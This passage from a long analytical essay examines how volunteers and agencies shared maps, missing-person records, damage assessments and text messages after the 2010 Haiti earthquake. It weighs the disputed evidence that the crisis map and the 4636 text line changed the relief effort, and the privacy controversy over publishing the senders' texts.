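By mid-March, OpenStreetMap was the standard source of map data for most UN agencies in Haiti, mostly because people could copy the data and use it elsewhere. Volunteers converted it into the formats that aid agencies' software used, and some rescuers loaded it onto handheld navigation devices. In late January, the geographer Muki Haklay found it more detailed in the affected towns than Google Maps or the road data that the UN was using. It still lacked many street names, which satellite images don't show. MapAction, which had used it to produce maps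 for OCHA, estimated that the mapping would normally have taken about a year.

This was too late for most rescue teams. Olafsson did not know that OpenStreetMap existed, and the only team he knew of that used it, from Fairfax County in Virginia, did so on days eight to ten. Others may have used it without knowing, on MapAction's printed maps. OpenStreetMap was mainly useful for moving supplies and managing camps.

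A common map also made it easier to clear up duplicate records of hospitals and clinics. Several agencies kept their own lists, and the same place could appear three times under its French, Haitian Creole and English names. OCHA and MapAction asked volunteers to find 105 facilities that had no coordinates, and the World Food Programme and the US embassy made similar requests. The call went out at 2:40 a.m. on 22 January, and about 35 hours later volunteers had located 102 of the facilities and checked each against aerial photographs. They published the list in several standard formats through Sahana, an open-source disaster management system. More than 8,000 people visited the site or downloaded the data.

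But agencies went on building separate databases of schools, health facilities and water points. When two members of the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team arrived in late March, they found several groups designing these databases and training scores of Haitians to do surveys, with little coordination. The two members proposed a common list of things to record and asked everyone to add their results to OpenStreetMap. Soden and Palen acknowledge that neither the government nor the agencies adopted the map as fully as the team had hoped.

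Roads were probably easier to share because agencies needed the same information about them and volunteers abroad could trace them. Someone has to visit a school to record it, and agencies want different details, such as the number of pupils, the number of latrines, or whether the walls are safe. Each agency also has to report to its own donors. Agencies still have these reasons to do separate surveys even if they agree on data formats.

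One agency, the International Organization for Migration (IOM), did take up the shared map. It hired a team of 21 Haitian mappers in August 2010, whose core members mostly came from Cité Soleil, a poor district of the capital. When cholera broke out that October, the team switched from mapping camps to mapping treatment sites, and soon gave the health cluster an updated list every week. IOM later doubled the team, but by June 2011 it was unhappy about the cost and had largely ended its support.

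### How separate lists of missing people became one

In the first days, people looking for relatives posted names on several websites, in Facebook groups and on news sites such as CNN's iReport. A sister in Montreal might search one list while a neighbour reported on another that the missing person was alive. Each new site made it less likely that she would see the neighbour's report.

The sites could merge because a format for such records already existed. Volunteers wrote the People Finder Interchange Format after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when families in the United States faced the same problem. In this format, a person record holds facts that rarely change, such as a name, age and home town, and a note holds news about that person, such as who saw them and when. Every record has an identifier that includes the name of the site where it began, and it keeps that identifier when copied.

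An invented example shows what this makes possible.

| Kind | Identifier | Refers to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | SiteA/101 | | Marie Joseph, Carrefour |
| Note | SiteA/102 | SiteA/101 | Her sister is looking for her |
| Person | SiteB/77 | | Mari Jozèf, Carrefour |
| Note | SiteB/78 | SiteB/77 | Seen alive on 15 January |
| Note | SiteC/5 | SiteA/101 | Same person as SiteB/77 |

If a third site copies both lists twice, it still has only two person records, because its software can match the identifiers. Software can't determine for certain that Marie Joseph and Mari Jozèf are the same woman, so a person adds the last note, which links the records without deleting either. If the link is wrong, someone can ignore it and still use the original information.

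Google launched Person Finder, which uses this format, within three days of the earthquake. Tim Schwartz, whose missing-persons site had supplied the first version of the 4636 page, merged his list into Person Finder. Other sites could exchange records with it or put its search box on their own pages, so people could search the same data from a familiar website.

Much of the information was in ordinary prose, which no format can merge automatically. Schwartz built a second microtasking page to handle it, and Munro organised the volunteers. The page showed them a blog comment or message beside Person Finder. They searched for anyone mentioned, then updated the existing record or created a new one. Searching first stopped them from adding the same person repeatedly. The task also suited English speakers who wanted to help but could not translate Haitian Creole.

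The Red Cross kept its own register, Family Links, so families had to check two places. It had good reason to keep the register separate, because it has long experience of tracing people in wars, where a public list can put them in danger.

### How experts divided up the damage assessment

After the earthquake, several organisations mapped damaged buildings from satellite images. Kerle and Hoffman reproduce six maps of parts of Port-au-Prince, made by French, German and Italian centres, the UN's cartographers and the NGO iMMAP. All six show physical destruction, but their categories and symbols differ, so a relief worker could not easily combine them. Kerle and Hoffman knew of no study that had asked users what they needed.

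The World Bank instead hired ImageCat, a company that assesses disaster damage, to organise a single large group, the Global Earth Observation Catastrophe Assessment Network (GEO-CAN). *Haiti Earthquake and Crowd-Sourcing* (Bevington, Eguchi and colleagues, 2010) describes GEO-CAN's work. All four authors worked for ImageCat.

They divided the city into squares of 500 by 500 metres. A volunteer checked out one square, compared images from before and after the earthquake, marked the damaged buildings, and checked the square back in. No two people needed to work on the same square. In the first phase, more than 50 specialists used satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Within 48 hours they had found more than 5,000 collapsed buildings in an area of 133 square kilometres.

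The World Bank then paid for aircraft to photograph the area at 15 centimetres per pixel. The network grew to more than 600 people from 131 institutions in 23 countries. Its members outlined each building that had collapsed or was very heavily damaged, the two worst grades on a five-point European scale, and recorded how confident they were in each judgement. In less than three weeks they marked close to 30,000 buildings.

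The better images accounted for much of the improvement. Kerle and Hoffman cite a finding that the aerial photographs revealed about ten times as much damage as the satellite images. That figure must come from a different comparison than ImageCat's totals, which rose only sixfold even though the second phase covered more than four times the area and added a second grade of damage. Either way, a quick satellite count could be far too low.

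Even very good photographs missed a lot of damage. A building that loses a floor but keeps its roof can look intact from above. Engineers led by Cambridge University used photographs taken at an angle, which also show the walls, but Kerle and Hoffman report that the analysts still recognised only about 63% of the buildings that inspectors on the ground had found heavily damaged or destroyed. Bevington and colleagues called the results accurate for the total number of collapsed buildings. Both can be true, because a total can be about right, or can be corrected statistically, even when many individual buildings are misclassified.

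Meanwhile, UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis programme, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were also working from the aerial photographs. They wanted to grade every building, including the undamaged ones, and they checked samples on the ground with Haiti's national mapping centre. This extra work is the main reason the complete assessment took about two months, although GEO-CAN had finished its part in three weeks.

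The organisations eventually pooled their results in February and March for the government's needs assessment, which required one set of figures for the cost of rebuilding. GEO-CAN had also estimated the floor space of the damaged buildings, and this was used to calculate the costs. Having a single user with a deadline probably did more to bring the work together than any technical standard. The first responders had no authority to make the mapmakers combine their work, and the six different maps came out while people were still using them to direct aid.

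Some of this overlap was useful. When a second team graded the same buildings independently, the differences between the two sets of grades showed how reliable the photographs were. Six teams doing similar mapping provided no such check because they did not compare their maps.

The three cases ended in different ways:

| Case | What reduced the duplication | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Base map | Freely licensed images and data that anyone could download | Separate surveys of schools, clinics and water points |
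| Missing people | A record format that existed before the earthquake | The Red Cross register |
| Damage assessment | A grid of assigned squares, then one joint assessment | Early maps with incompatible categories |

### The five recommendations, and Munro's objection

Crowley and Chan concluded that the agencies and the volunteer and technical communities needed a permanent connection that they could agree on between disasters. They recommended five things:

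1. A neutral forum where the two sides could discuss problems and settle disagreements.
2. A place to try out new tools, where failure would be acceptable.
3. A field team that could take the best tools to a disaster and help the clusters to use them.
4. A group of universities to evaluate the work and train both sides.
5. A clear procedure for working together, including common data standards and agreed roles.

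The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's abstract describes a four-part framework. This is consistent with the five-item version if the fifth item is the connection and the other four are the bodies that would maintain it, as the later chapters present them.

The volunteers also had to change, because OCHA's McDonald said that a partner had to be as dependable in an obscure disaster as in a famous one. Some groups that had been prominent in Haiti did much less after the floods in Pakistan later in 2010, which puzzled many aid workers. In Pakistan, volunteers had fewer images to work from, fewer affected people had mobile phones, and nobody had agreed to protect or pay volunteers who went. Crowley and Chan proposed written agreements on what each group would provide.

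Munro, one of the 41 people interviewed for the report, objected to how it described Mission 4636. Its diagram showed messages passing through InSTEDD's software to the volunteer translators, then through Ushahidi to the responders. He calculated that at most 3 to 4% of the messages took this route, since most came straight from the phone companies. On his blog, Jungle Light Speed, he complained that the report had made the non-profits' small share look like the whole effort.

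His objection to the diagram is fair, and his figures agree with the small number of messages that the students mapped. The objection is less fair to the text, which separately describes the Haitians abroad who translated thousands of messages a day. But the text also mistakenly calls the company CrowdFlower an NGO, so its account of this part of the work is not very careful.

The mistake affects the recommendations, because someone who thinks that NGOs and their software carried the messages is likely to want to connect those NGOs to the UN. Munro thought that agencies should work directly with people from the affected country, at home and abroad, and suggested about ten of them for every outside volunteer. None of the five recommendations is specifically about Haitians or people in their position, although Crowley and Chan wanted their forum to include governments that had received aid.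 Munro had a stake in this dispute, but he had the records of how much message traffic there was.

### Shared data since 2010

Ushahidi helped set up the Standby Task Force, a body of trained volunteers who could start work before a larger crowd had formed. Verity, who had found the Haiti map useless, helped write the group's working procedures. In March 2011, he asked the mappers to help OCHA during the war in Libya. The volunteers had changed little about the technology, but they had found out beforehand what someone like Verity needed.

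OpenStreetMap's volunteers built a Tasking Manager, which lets a person reserve one square of the map while tracing it. Like ImageCat's grid, it prevents duplicate work, but it doesn't require volunteers to be registered experts.

OCHA's main contribution was the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a website it opened in 2014. Agencies publish their spreadsheets and map files there, so others can download the data itself and not just a document about it. OneResponse could not offer this, and the new site can partly because far more agencies now expect to share their files.

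OCHA and its partners also developed the Humanitarian Exchange Language (HXL), a simple standard for spreadsheets. An agency keeps its own column headings and adds a row of tags underneath. Suppose two agencies in Haiti are distributing water.

| | Place | People supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Agency A's headings | Komin | Moun ki jwenn dlo |
| Agency B's headings | Town | Beneficiaries |
| Tags that both add | #adm2+name | #reached |

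A program can now combine the two spreadsheets even though they are in different languages, because the tags identify the columns. In 2010, someone would have retyped them. But the tags don't show whether the agencies counted the same people. If Agency A reports giving water to 500 people in Carrefour and Agency B reports 300, the total is 800 only if no one received water from both, and the agencies still have to talk to each other to find out.

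These systems depend on people whose jobs have become much less secure. In early 2025, the United States froze most of its foreign aid and then closed most of USAID's programmes. In April, Tom Fletcher, the head of OCHA, told staff that the office was almost $60 million short and would cut about a fifth of its posts. The freeze also took the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network offline for months. A data-sharing website can stay online through such cuts while its data go out of date, because other organisations collect most of the data. A coordinator might not notice that nobody had updated a correctly tagged file since the surveyors lost their jobs.

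Funding cuts give agencies a reason to share tools, but they also remove the people who arrange the sharing. Agencies now risk duplicating work on AI tools too. Data Friendly Space, a non-profit, offers GANNET, an assistant that answers questions from humanitarian reports. OCHA has added Ask ReliefWeb, which answers questions about the reports in its own library. Both use a language model to find the few facts a user needs in a set of documents, which exhausted staff did by hand in 2010. Having both tools could be useful, since a user could compare their answers. But if neither team tests its tool on the other team's questions, agencies pay twice for the software and learn little about which tool to trust.

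OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data has published a catalogue of predictive models and a procedure for having outside experts review them. The catalogue lets an agency see whether someone has already built a model to forecast, for example, floods or displacement. Like the 2010 list of hospitals, it helps only those who check it before they start work, and only if someone keeps it up to date.

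## Did the crisis map and the text messages change the relief effort?

Sharing information faster helps people in a disaster only if responders see it and do something they would not have done anyway. Suppose a team receives 100 reports, reads 80 and takes aid to 30 of the places described, but 25 of those places were already on its list. The project's organisers could truthfully give 100, 80 or 30 as a sign of success, but the reports changed what happened in only five places. Nobody has published an equivalent of that last figure for Haiti.

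### Did responders see the reports?

The US military read the messages sent to 4636. It had told the organisers which reports it wanted, and the Coast Guard noticed when volunteers stopped translating every message. Munro wrote in 2010 that, within two weeks of the earthquake, responders had told his team they could handle more messages than they were getting.

This partly answers an objection from Kentaro Toyama, an IT researcher, quoted in Slee (2010), *Macrowikinomics 2*. Toyama argued that response teams in Haiti were already overwhelmed, so more information only added to their unread mail. That was true of OCHA, whose staff could not keep up with their inbox, but apparently not of the Coast Guard and the Marines, who had spare capacity and a chain of command to pass requests along.

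It is harder to say who used the public map. While the map was still running, Meier wrote that several key responders were following it but had no time to record which reports they had answered. Mission 4636's website listed organisations that used the maps for planning, including the Red Cross, the World Food Programme and USAID, but gave no examples of what they had done. Verity of OCHA got nothing from the map, although the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* describes his experience as far from universal.

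The aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson is a clearer case. Its crew asked the students in Boston to help identify coordinates, so at least one responder was using the team, though to find places. Munro pointed out that the crew was asking students in Massachusetts for directions when millions of Haitians were nearby.

### Did they act on them?

The case for an effect rests mainly on statements by people who took part in the work.

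| Who | What they claimed | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| US Marines, according to Meier | The map helped them save hundreds of lives | Describing the results of their own operation |
| US military, according to Munro | 4636 helped save hundreds of lives and bring the first aid to thousands of people | The same |
| Craig Fugate, head of FEMA, the US disaster agency | The map was the most accurate one of the crisis | An official of the government leading the American effort, with no obvious stake in Ushahidi |
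| Heinzelman and Waters, for the United States Institute of Peace | Responders used the map to decide how, when and where to send resources | They had worked on the map, and the institute had donated to the effort |
| Munro | The messages helped aid reach places outside the capital | He ran the volunteer platform |

Meier and Munro credited different systems with saving what were probably the same lives. The Marines received the 4636 feed directly and were also in contact with the students in Boston, so adding the two claims would count people twice. In one case, two reports of medical emergencies in Grand Goâve, west of the capital, went straight from the translation platform to the Marines, who saved two people. Two Haitians, a graphic designer in Montreal and a writer in France, had processed the reports. According to Munro, the Marines thanked only the students, and the two Haitians learned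 what had happened from the students' blog.

The figure of "hundreds" is hard to check. The military shared about a dozen cases with the organisers at the time but did not publish the details, because it would have had to declassify them. Coast Guard staff did not always know how a dispatch had ended. Munro chose not to list the cases he knew about, because he felt a triumphant tone was wrong when so many people could not be helped. That is a decent reason, but it means outsiders cannot examine those cases.

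About 3% of the messages in CrowdFlower's table were emergencies. At that rate, the full 80,000 messages would have included roughly 2,500 emergencies. To save 300 lives from these alone, responders would have had to save someone in about one emergency in eight. This isn't impossible, because the share of emergencies was probably higher in the first two weeks, which the table does not cover. But Munro wrote that most of the lives were saved in less dramatic ways, by sending supplies to hospitals and to groups that included infants, pregnant women and the sick. Nobody can count the people who would have died without a particular delivery of water, so the military's figure must be partly an estimate. Munro wrote in 2010 of "tens of thousands" receiving their first aid, and later only of thousands.

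One of the best documented cases is a delivery of diesel to a clinic. On 20 January, a volunteer told the 4636 chat room that the clinic, where a friend of hers was working, was desperately short of fuel. Someone had emailed asking for the need to be added to the Ushahidi map. An emergency manager then phoned to check that the request was genuine and passed it to a senior FEMA adviser, who was to contact the military through the State Department. The next day the clinic reported that ten of its most critical patients had been moved to the American hospital ship.

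Munro thought that people had arranged the delivery by ordinary means and used the map only as a convenient place to store the request. But the volunteer mentioned the call after the request to use the map, and she wrote that the clinic was grateful for the fast response it got once its need was on the map. The emergency manager may therefore have called because he saw the entry. The messages are consistent with both explanations, and only the manager could confirm which is correct.

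Munro's strongest claim is about places other agencies had not reached. The UN and the large NGOs worked mainly from the airport, and he wrote that the most common response to 4636 messages was to take supplies to people outside Port-au-Prince. His example is the three texts from around Diquini, sent before the World Food Programme delivered aid there. But he gives no evidence that the programme had seen them, and it could have learned of the need from a pastor, a radio station or one of its own drivers.

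Munro knew of no case in which the military answered a request for food alone from a group of fewer than 1,000 people. When the volunteer translators heard from groups of about 200, they first tried to direct them to food distribution points, and then in some cases sent their own money, so the messages did bring some of these people aid.

### Would they have acted anyway?

The best-known claims, that the map and texts led rescuers to people trapped in the rubble, are the weakest. Rescuers had found 132 people alive by the time the government ended the search on 23 January, according to ICT4Peace. That figure probably covers only organised rescue teams, since Haitians had been digging out their neighbours from the first night. The 4636 text line opened about four days after the earthquake, so texts could have guided rescue teams for only about a week. The two people from InSTEDD who took messages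 to the rescue teams at the airport knew of one person rescued in that time, a foreigner they met as he was leaving Haiti.

The 4636 number seems more likely to have mattered in everyday emergencies. Most of the medical cases reported to it, such as a car crash or a birth, were not directly related to the earthquake. Haiti's own emergency line was out of action, so without 4636 the man whose wife was in labour in Delmas could have asked a neighbour for help or tried to reach a hospital, but he could not have asked the US Coast Guard. For the few people like him, the messages probably brought help that would not otherwise have come.

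The messages may have mattered less for bulk supplies in the capital. The blog post *Three questions on crowdsourcing humanitarian need (post Haiti, Ushahidi, EIS, 4636 etc)* questions whether anyone taking water to Port-au-Prince in the early days needed much detail from the public. Knowing where people were concentrated, which roads were open and who the local partners were might have been enough. In a city without water, even a thousand texts asking for it would not have changed the delivery plan, though a single text from a hillside that no agency had visited could have.

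Munro also argued that the service would have paid for itself even with a small effect. A leader of the search and rescue teams had told him that each successful rescue cost about $1 million, and Munro estimated that paying for all the work on 4636 would have cost about a quarter of that. The comparison leaves out what responders spent on answering the messages, and the $1 million is one person's estimate. Munro's argument is still a reasonable one for running such a service when nobody can measure its effect exactly.

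### Was the information operationally useless?

Paul Currion, a consultant on information technology for humanitarian operations, made the best-known case against the map in October 2010. He went through the roughly 3,000 messages that Ushahidi Haiti had made public, looking for a use for them, and ended up clicking on one report after another, which he would never have had time to do in the field. In the passages that Slee quotes, he concluded that such data were "operationally useless" in a large disaster.

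Currion reasoned that aid agencies do not work on individual cases. An agency supplying clean water to a million people needs to know how many people are in each place, what water sources they have and what it can deliver. Messages that people choose to send cannot provide that information, however many there are. Search and rescue was an exception, because a team can act on a specific request from a specific place and has a chain of command that makes someone respond. Currion accepted that Ushahidi had helped there, but he thought that rescue was a small part of most relief operations and that nobody in the wider humanitarian system could ensure a response to any one message.

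Munro replied on his blog that Currion had reviewed the wrong data. He said the public data were only 1 to 2% of what had passed through 4636 (nearer 4%, by his own total of 80,000), and lacked the senders' phone numbers, the labels showing which reports were actionable, and the reports about unaccompanied children. He also said Currion had imagined himself in the field instead of speaking to the organisers or the responders. According to Munro, the responders had decided for themselves what was actionable, and their list included individual requests for water, the subject of Currion's example.

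Currion and Munro disagreed more about who the user was than about usefulness. Currion had in mind an agency planning for a whole population, and his argument fits what OCHA's staff said about needing totals. Munro had in mind a military that could send a helicopter to one address, and that military kept asking for messages. They also contradicted each other on a point of fact. Currion accepted that the map had a role in search and rescue but little else, while Munro wrote that 4636 had done little for search and rescue and had mainly helped direct aid to large groups. Munro is more believable on rescue because he was giving up the most flattering claim he could have made. Whether the texts directed aid to large groups depends on how often responders learned from them about places they had not known about. Munro proposed judging the reports this way, by comparing them with the other information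 available, but he published no such comparison.

Other supporters made weaker arguments. According to TechChange's summary of the debate, they pointed to rescues in the first days and to new software that would filter and verify reports. Robert Kirkpatrick, the director of the UN's Global Pulse programme, argued that people in disasters would keep producing such information whether or not agencies wanted it, and that agencies would have to answer for ignoring it. He was right that people would keep producing it, but agencies can be obliged to read reports that turn out not to help. On his blog, Meier agreed with a colleague that the dispute was between using new tools effectively and collecting information in traditional ways, rather than between "Crowd Sorcerers" and "Muggles". He also saw no point in answering every issue Currion raised, because many had little to do with crowdsourcing.

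Currion said he would change his mind if someone showed him a larger set of data or testimony from users. By his account, he heard only repeated anecdotes about how much the head of FEMA had liked the map. When he asked Munro where the serious reviews were being discussed so that he could contribute, Munro told him to volunteer. Munro had argued that reviews of humanitarian work should be private so that people can be honest. He had a point, but he was also asking critics to accept a claim of hundreds of lives saved without seeing the records behind it.

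### The independent evaluation

Ushahidi Haiti commissioned Morrow and colleagues to evaluate how the map had affected the first two weeks of the response. They planned to work in Boston and Haiti, using three of the OECD's standard criteria for judging aid: effectiveness, efficiency and relevance. They wanted to find out how widely organisations had used the map, how well the volunteers had run it, how people in Haiti had heard about it and whether it had met a real need.

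This was a sensible plan, but two weeks was too short. The students mapped messages sent to 4636 for only about one of those weeks, and the number's busiest week came just afterwards.

Because the evaluators did not travel to Haiti, they could not reach the workers in Mirebalais either, so they relied heavily on the volunteers. According to Munro, the evaluators had misunderstood how the work was organised and had planned to ask only about Ushahidi's software. By the time they realised, a university ethics board had approved the questions, and getting changes approved would have taken too long. About 95% of the workforce therefore received an online questionnaire about software they had not used, in English, the third language of most of them. Few replied. Even if everyone had replied, the answers would not have shown whether aid arrived, because most of the translators did not know.

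Meier called the findings mixed, and described the report as the only comprehensive, professional and independent evaluation of the project. According to Munro, the evaluators found a lack of evidence that the public map had contributed to the responses to texts sent to the number 4636, and conceded that they had not fully reviewed Mission 4636. They also criticised the publication of the texts.

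Munro disputed that the evaluation was independent. He wrote that the evaluators had let members of Ushahidi Haiti and some outsiders, including himself, write and rewrite much of the text together online. This makes the unfavourable finding about the map more convincing, because people who had worked on the map had a chance to argue against it. But the study never reached the responders' records or the people who sent the messages, so its lack of evidence does not show that the map had no effect.

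### How weak evidence became strong claims

Much stronger claims were in print before the evaluation came out. *Macrowikinomics*, a 2010 book on mass collaboration by Don Tapscott and Anthony Williams, opens with a text sent from Port-au-Prince on Sunday 17 January. They say volunteers translated it and put it on a map that emergency responders were watching, which helped save a seven-year-old girl. The events can't have happened this way, because the map carried no 4636 messages until two days later.

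Munro thought the story might have come from a speech on 21 January by Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state. Clinton said that an American team had pulled a seven-year-old girl and two women from a collapsed supermarket that Monday, after they sent a text asking for help. She had just praised interactive maps for helping to identify needs, but did not credit one with this rescue. Munro wrote that the three had texted their families and that Haitian radio had announced it, though it was unclear whether the announcement had brought the rescuers. If Munro was right, people were citing a rescue that began with texts to families, and perhaps a radio broadcast, as proof of what crisis mapping could do. Even Currion, who complained that nobody was correcting such stories, accepted that the map had contributed to rescues.

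Less dramatic claims spread in the same way. IRIN's *Message your way out of a crisis* (June 2010) reports that Ushahidi's software had "proved vital" in Haiti. OCHA ran IRIN at the time, yet one of OCHA's own information officers had found no use for the software. Several early reviews came from organisations that had funded the work, including the Institute of Peace and the Knight Foundation.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which ran the broadcasts from 4636, surveyed its own users. It telephoned about 400 of some 20,000 subscribers and reported that 94% found the service very useful. Munro had the messages those 400 numbers had sent, and checked the sample against them:

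- The 400 had used words such as *enfòmasyon* ("information") far more often than chance would explain, so they were probably keener than most on an information service.
- More than 10% of the numbers belonged to people who had sent in weather reports when 4636 was used for that.
- The survey did not separate people who had received only the broadcasts from people to whom a volunteer had replied individually.

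The weather reporters make the 94% figure hard to accept as a share of all 400 people. That would be 376 satisfied people. Since the list included more than 40 weather reporters, at least 16 of them would have had to call an earthquake information service very useful, even if everybody else did too. Munro concluded that the 94% must cover only those who answered the phone. He was presuming this, and he was still in dispute with the foundation about the broadcasts that had swamped his volunteers, but it is the most likely explanation. Even a perfect sample would not have settled much, because people can be glad of advice about clean water without receiving any clean water.

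### What would have answered the question

The organisers already had much of the data a good evaluation needed. Each message had a phone number and a time, and most of the useful ones had a location. The military would have had to add which reports it had acted on, what the crew found when they arrived, and whether the place was already on a list before the text came in. Only the last of these shows what the message changed, and a duty officer could have recorded it in a second or two.

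Someone could then have phoned a random sample of senders a few weeks later, including those whose messages had led to nothing, and asked what help had come, when, and from whom. This was feasible, since more than a year after the earthquake Clémenzo, a master's student at the London School of Economics, interviewed fifteen people whose messages were on the Ushahidi map.

Nobody could have justified ignoring some messages at random to measure their effect, especially since the military had capacity to spare. But the broadcasts accidentally created something close to an experiment, because on some days messages waited for hours and the senders had no way of knowing. Comparing people who reported similar emergencies just before and during a backlog would have shown how much the speed of translation mattered, though the comparison would have had to account for the broadcasts also changing who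 was texting.

There seems to be no published evaluation of this kind for an AI tool used in an emergency in 2025 or 2026, although agencies may have done some privately. The recent studies of AI translation discussed earlier scored sentences or counted errors in hospital instructions, but did not track whether anyone received help after a message was translated. The National Weather Service's translation project had no plan setting out its goals, so evaluators had no agreed result to measure.

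Some of the work would be easier now, because an assistant such as GANNET or Ask ReliefWeb can log every question and answer automatically. Nobody had that much information about who was reading the Haiti map. But the logs can't show whether an answer changed where a truck went. To find that out, an agency could ask staff to write down their plans before they consult the tool, record what they do afterwards, and then check with people at the destination whether the truck arrived.

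## Who was accountable to the people who sent the messages?

Mission 4636's organisers answered to one another, to the responders who wanted the messages and, once the US State Department was paying the workers in Mirebalais, to the department as well. Nobody had the job of answering to the people who had sent the messages. Those people could not see what a volunteer had written about them, and most of them probably never learned that some of the messages were on a public website.

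### The argument over publishing the texts

Mission 4636 kept the messages off the web because they contained personal details. When Ushahidi Haiti began taking them in the second week, Mission 4636's organisers asked it to publish only each report's category and location. Ushahidi Haiti's team in Boston hid the number each text had come from but published the text itself, including any names and phone numbers that senders had typed. About 3,000 messages appeared on the map this way.

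According to Munro, the students had asked two of their professors whether this was acceptable, and the professors said it was if people knew they were sending their messages to a public map. That is a sensible test, and the project seems to have failed it. All fifteen senders Clémenzo interviewed remembered 4636, but only two had heard of Ushahidi Haiti or its map. The sample is small, and he may not have chosen it at random. But even if the true share were 40%, about the highest consistent with two in fifteen, most senders would not have known. The two who had heard of the project or its map could also have found out after they sent their texts.

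Meier gave a very different account in 2013 on his blog, iRevolutions. He wrote that Munro had agreed in writing to publication after two lawyers found that the senders had given implied consent, and he posted a screenshot of the email. He said the team would not have published the messages if either lawyer had objected. He also said that nobody in Mission 4636 had emailed him to demand that the texts stay private, and that none of the Haitian volunteers he met in Boston, the Haitian journalists who interviewed the team or the Haitians who called in to its radio interviews had asked for this. He and Munro had written a peer-reviewed paper together a few months after the earthquake, and he thought they would have discussed any such objection there.

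Meier also argued that the team had no time to second-guess the lawyers or hold workshops on consent, because a week had passed and people might still have been alive under the rubble. The team mapped only the most urgent messages, and several humanitarian colleagues agreed that the risk was minimal. Publishing the messages let Haitians abroad and aid agencies in Haiti use the information too.

The email is strong evidence that Munro gave way, but he could still have objected earlier, since people often accept decisions they have argued against. The two lawyers may also be the two professors. If so, Meier remembers their advice as approval, while Munro remembers approval with a condition. Munro makes the broader claim on Jungle Light Speed that most people in Mission 4636 opposed the public map. He gives no count, so this is hard to check. Meier's only evidence against it is that no complaint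 reached him, but most of the volunteers worked on a separate website and had little reason to write to him.

The need for speed justified sending the messages to rescuers, who were already getting them through the protected feed, but it is a weaker reason for publishing names. The students wrote a title and description for each report by hand, so they could have left the names out with little extra work. The government ended the search for survivors on 23 January, about four days after the first 4636 messages reached the map, and from then on the team could have removed the names. Meier is right that many people who might have helped had no access to the feed. A category, a place and a short summary would have been enough for most of them, though not for someone searching the map for a relative.

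Implied consent has the same limit. A man trapped in a building would surely agree to anything that might bring a rescuer. By texting a number he had heard about on the radio, he accepted that people who could help would read his message. It is a much bigger step to assume he also agreed to let anyone read it on the web for as long as the site stayed up.

### What a US security agency did with the site

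Munro reported that a leaked document from the US Department of Homeland Security listed Ushahidi Haiti among 50 websites the department was following. He concluded that some people who had asked for help and received none "nonetheless had their identities logged by a foreign security agency as a potential threat".

The listing is well supported. LatAm Journalism Review's *U.S. government regularly monitoring news blogs, social media* also names Ushahidi Haiti among the monitored sites, along with the Drudge Report and a New York Times blog. It reports that the department's operations centre itself published the list, so "leaked" may be the wrong word.

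The rest of Munro's conclusion goes beyond what the documents show. The Department of Homeland Security's *Haiti Social Media Disaster Monitoring Initiative* (2010), a privacy assessment dated 21 January, describes a plan to read public websites for news about the relief effort. Staff were not to open accounts on any site and were to delete personal details before passing information on. The assessment lists about thirty example sites, including several about terrorism and one about wildfires in Los Angeles but none specific to Haiti, which suggests that someone had reused an older list. Together, the documents make it likely that officials looked at the map, but they do not show that anyone recorded a sender's name or treated a sender as a threat.

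Still, the promise to delete personal details covered only the Haiti project, and the Department of Homeland Security soon wanted to keep more. In February 2011 it issued *Publicly Available Social Media Monitoring and Situational Awareness Initiative System of Records*, the kind of notice that US agencies must publish when they keep records they can look up by a person's name or other identifier. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the department intended to store what it collected for up to five years and share it through international networks.

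In its 2010 assessment, the department also reasoned that people who post on public websites have "no reasonable expectation of privacy", can limit who sees their posts and can correct them through their own accounts. This was wrong for the Haitians whose texts to 4636 appeared on the map, because someone else had put their words online and they had no account through which to change them.

Publication probably made less difference to the Department of Homeland Security than to anyone else who could open the map, because the Coast Guard, which is part of the department, was already receiving the full messages and calling the senders back.

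### The Libya map

A year later, the UN faced the same choice over a map that volunteers made for OCHA during the fighting in Libya. The map was private at first. Munro wrote that people from Libya, or with close ties to it, had joined on that condition because they feared being linked to what might look like foreign interference. When OCHA made the map public, every Libyan volunteer left.

Munro took this from another account and did not say how many people left. He suspected that OCHA, which had been criticised for ignoring crowdsourcing, wanted to show that it was using Ushahidi's software. He was guessing, and a public map also has the advantage of reaching small agencies that have no password.

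The risk was greater in Libya than in Haiti. The map carried reports favourable to the rebels from places that Gaddafi's forces briefly recaptured, so a harmless report could become dangerous within days. Munro suggested that someone outside the country with a reliable connection should watch for such changes, remove personal details and warn people whose earlier reports now put them at risk.

The Libyan volunteers knew what OCHA had decided and could leave in response, and the project lost the people who knew the country best. Most of the Haitians whose texts were on the map in Boston did not know there was anything to object to.

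### Who could correct a mistake?

Someone who texted 4636 could correct a mistake only by finding out about it and sending another text. The man in Delmas whose wife was in labour could not have known that the English version of his message left out his house number. About ten trusted volunteers could correct finished messages, but they checked one another's work without the sender's involvement. Several of the partner organisations published only in English, so a sender who found the map might well have been unable to read it.

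The Coast Guard's calls to senders were the best safeguard, because senders could explain what the translation had missed. Volunteers who wrote back could also find mistakes. But no one checked the reports that went unanswered, where a wrong category or location would have done the most harm.

The organisers were more careful about promises, as the neutral automatic reply shows. Many volunteers listened to Haitian radio over the internet, and the organisers could ask contacts at a few stations to correct a false rumour about the number. The broadcasts from 4636 had much less oversight. People texted back to complain about them, and Meier and Munro acknowledged that these requests "went unanswered". The Thomson Reuters Foundation had planned to work with the Haitian Red Cross to reply to individuals, but never did.

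While the map was still running, Meier proposed on iRevolutions a system that would have let Haitians check whether agencies had done what they claimed. Each cluster would have a protected website with the texts that concerned it, and organisations would mark the ones they intended to answer. An agency that claimed to have put up shelters near Jacmel, for example, would submit a photograph as proof, and people in the area would get a text asking them to go and see whether the shelters were there and report back. Meier was mostly interested in tracking responses and in paying people for small tasks, and he thought the idea "a little far out". It would have been difficult to run in January 2010, but it is the only proposal from that time that gave Haitians such a check.

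### Who got the credit?

By Munro's count, Haitians in Haiti and abroad did at least 90% of the work. To compare different kinds of work, he weighted each task by what Samasource paid for it. Translating a message counted for 25 points, categorising it for 5, locating it for 20 and creating a missing-person record for 10. Changing the weights made little difference. Even on a generous estimate, management and technical support took less than 1% of the time. Fred Michel in Montreal processed more messages than any non-Haitian organisation.

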